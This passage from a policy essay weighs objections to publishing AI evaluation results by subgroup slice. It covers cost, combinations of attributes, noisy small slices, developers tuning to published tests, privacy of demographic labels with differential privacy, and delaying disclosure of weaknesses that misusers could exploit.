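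This answers the objection for large developers but only partly for small ones. A start-up's medical device may pose the same risks to patients as a large company's, so the start-up may need equally large test samples. A regulator could pay for shared test sets, which would spread the cost, though developers might then train on them.

### Too many possible slices

Ten attributes with two values each, such as night or day and adult or child, define 20 single-attribute slices, 180 combinations of two attributes and 1,024 combinations of all ten. A test with 10,000 cases would have only about ten in each of the 1,024 combinations, even if the cases were spread evenly. Jung and colleagues had this problem when they sorted chatbot prompts into topics. More topics gave more specific descriptions, but they settled on 400 because each added topic left fewer votes per topic and made the models harder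 to tell apart.

Leaving out combinations, however, can hide weaknesses. Separate figures for women and for darker-skinned people can understate the error rate for darker-skinned women, and separate figures for subjects and for languages can likewise understate a chatbot's weakness on one subject in one language.

A rule can deal with most of this by requiring results for a short list of slices and the few combinations that the hazard analysis identifies. Auditors, or the public where possible, can search the individual results for others, but only by attributes that somebody has labelled or that software can infer. No reporting rule can guarantee a result for a situation nobody has thought of, and a table full of good scores might make people less inclined to look for such situations.

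### Noisy results for small slices

A company might fairly complain that a requirement to publish scores for small slices will cause false alarms. If a journalist reports the lowest of 50 scores, that score may be low only by chance. A competitor that tested fewer cases per slice could also look better or worse than it is.

The table should include small slices, because they are often the rare cases that the average conceals. It should also give intervals and the number of slices compared, to warn readers that some differences may be due to chance. Below some minimum number of cases, the table could label a slice "too few cases to judge" and give the raw counts. A smoothed estimate could appear beside the raw score but should not replace it, since smoothing can hide a real failure.

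If a company has tested its detector on only 19 children, the public should know that, even if the number of misses proves little and people may misread the results. Disclosing it also gives the company a reason to collect more cases before the next release.

### Tuning to the published slices

Developers will work hardest on the slices that appear in the table, which is partly the purpose of publishing them. Barocas and colleagues report that after *Gender Shades* revealed high error rates for darker-skinned women, the companies responsible reduced the gaps. A rule that made car companies better at detecting strollers would likewise be working as intended.

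Requiring per-slice results does harm when a developer improves a system's results on the test cases but not on similar cases in use, or neglects a slice that is not in the table. To prevent this, auditors can keep some test cases secret and replace them regularly. They can also test a few slices announced only afterwards, so that a developer gains little by working on the published list alone.

Burnell and colleagues recommend publishing every test case, which conflicts with keeping tests secret. The AAIMES guide warns that developers can generate new training examples from a published test, so evaluators would have to withhold a large share of the cases to reduce the risk substantially. One compromise is to publish the score and slice labels for every case but withhold the cases themselves until the test is retired. Until then, outsiders could check the averages, but not whether the cases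 labeled as self-harm advice were good tests of it. The guide leaves open how many cases to withhold, and this part of the objection remains unanswered.

### Privacy of group labels

Evaluators can report results by race, disability or gender only if they know these attributes for the people in the test. Barocas and colleagues point out that guessing them from appearance can be wrong and imposes a label on people who may reject it. Asking people is more accurate, but it places the burden of taking part on groups that are already disadvantaged. Some members of these groups may not want the evaluation to take place at all.

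Evaluators can reduce these problems by paying volunteers who describe themselves, and by using visible properties such as skin tone when those affect the system. They can also give the labels only to an auditor and publish only totals, but totals can still expose someone if a slice contains one or two people.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures so that nobody can work out one person's data from them. In a common version, the noise added to a count of failures has a standard deviation of

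√2 ÷ ε

where ε is smaller for stronger privacy. With ε = 1, this is about 1.4 failures. In a slice of 1,000 people, the failure rate would typically change by 0.14 percentage points, but in a slice of 25 it would change by 5.7 points. Privacy therefore costs the most accuracy in the smallest slices, which are already the least certain.

Voluntary labels and an auditor are a reasonable solution for most groups. They don't help when a group is so small that any useful figure would identify its members, or when its members refuse to be classified. In those cases, the table should list the result as unknown.

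### Telling misusers where a model is weakest

If a chatbot is more willing to help with weapons in one language, a table of results by language would show people seeking that help which language to use. Determined people can find such weaknesses by trial and error, but publishing the table would save them the effort and might help the less skilled.

This objection doesn't apply to most of the failures in earlier sections. Nobody gains an advantage from knowing that a detector misses strollers or that an X-ray model overlooks untreated collapsed lungs. The same is largely true of poor answers to people in distress. For these slices, the public should see everything in the minimum disclosure.

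When publishing the result for a weak slice could help someone deliberately misuse the model, the result can go to the auditor and the developer first. The public table would state that the developer is withholding a result, which it would have to publish once it fixes the weakness or a deadline passes. Without a deadline, a company could keep a serious flaw secret for as long as it sold the model.

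If the developer can't fix a weakness in time, the regulator would have to extend the secrecy, publish something that helps people misuse the model, or order the developer to restrict it. If the model's weights are already public, the developer can no longer restrict it.
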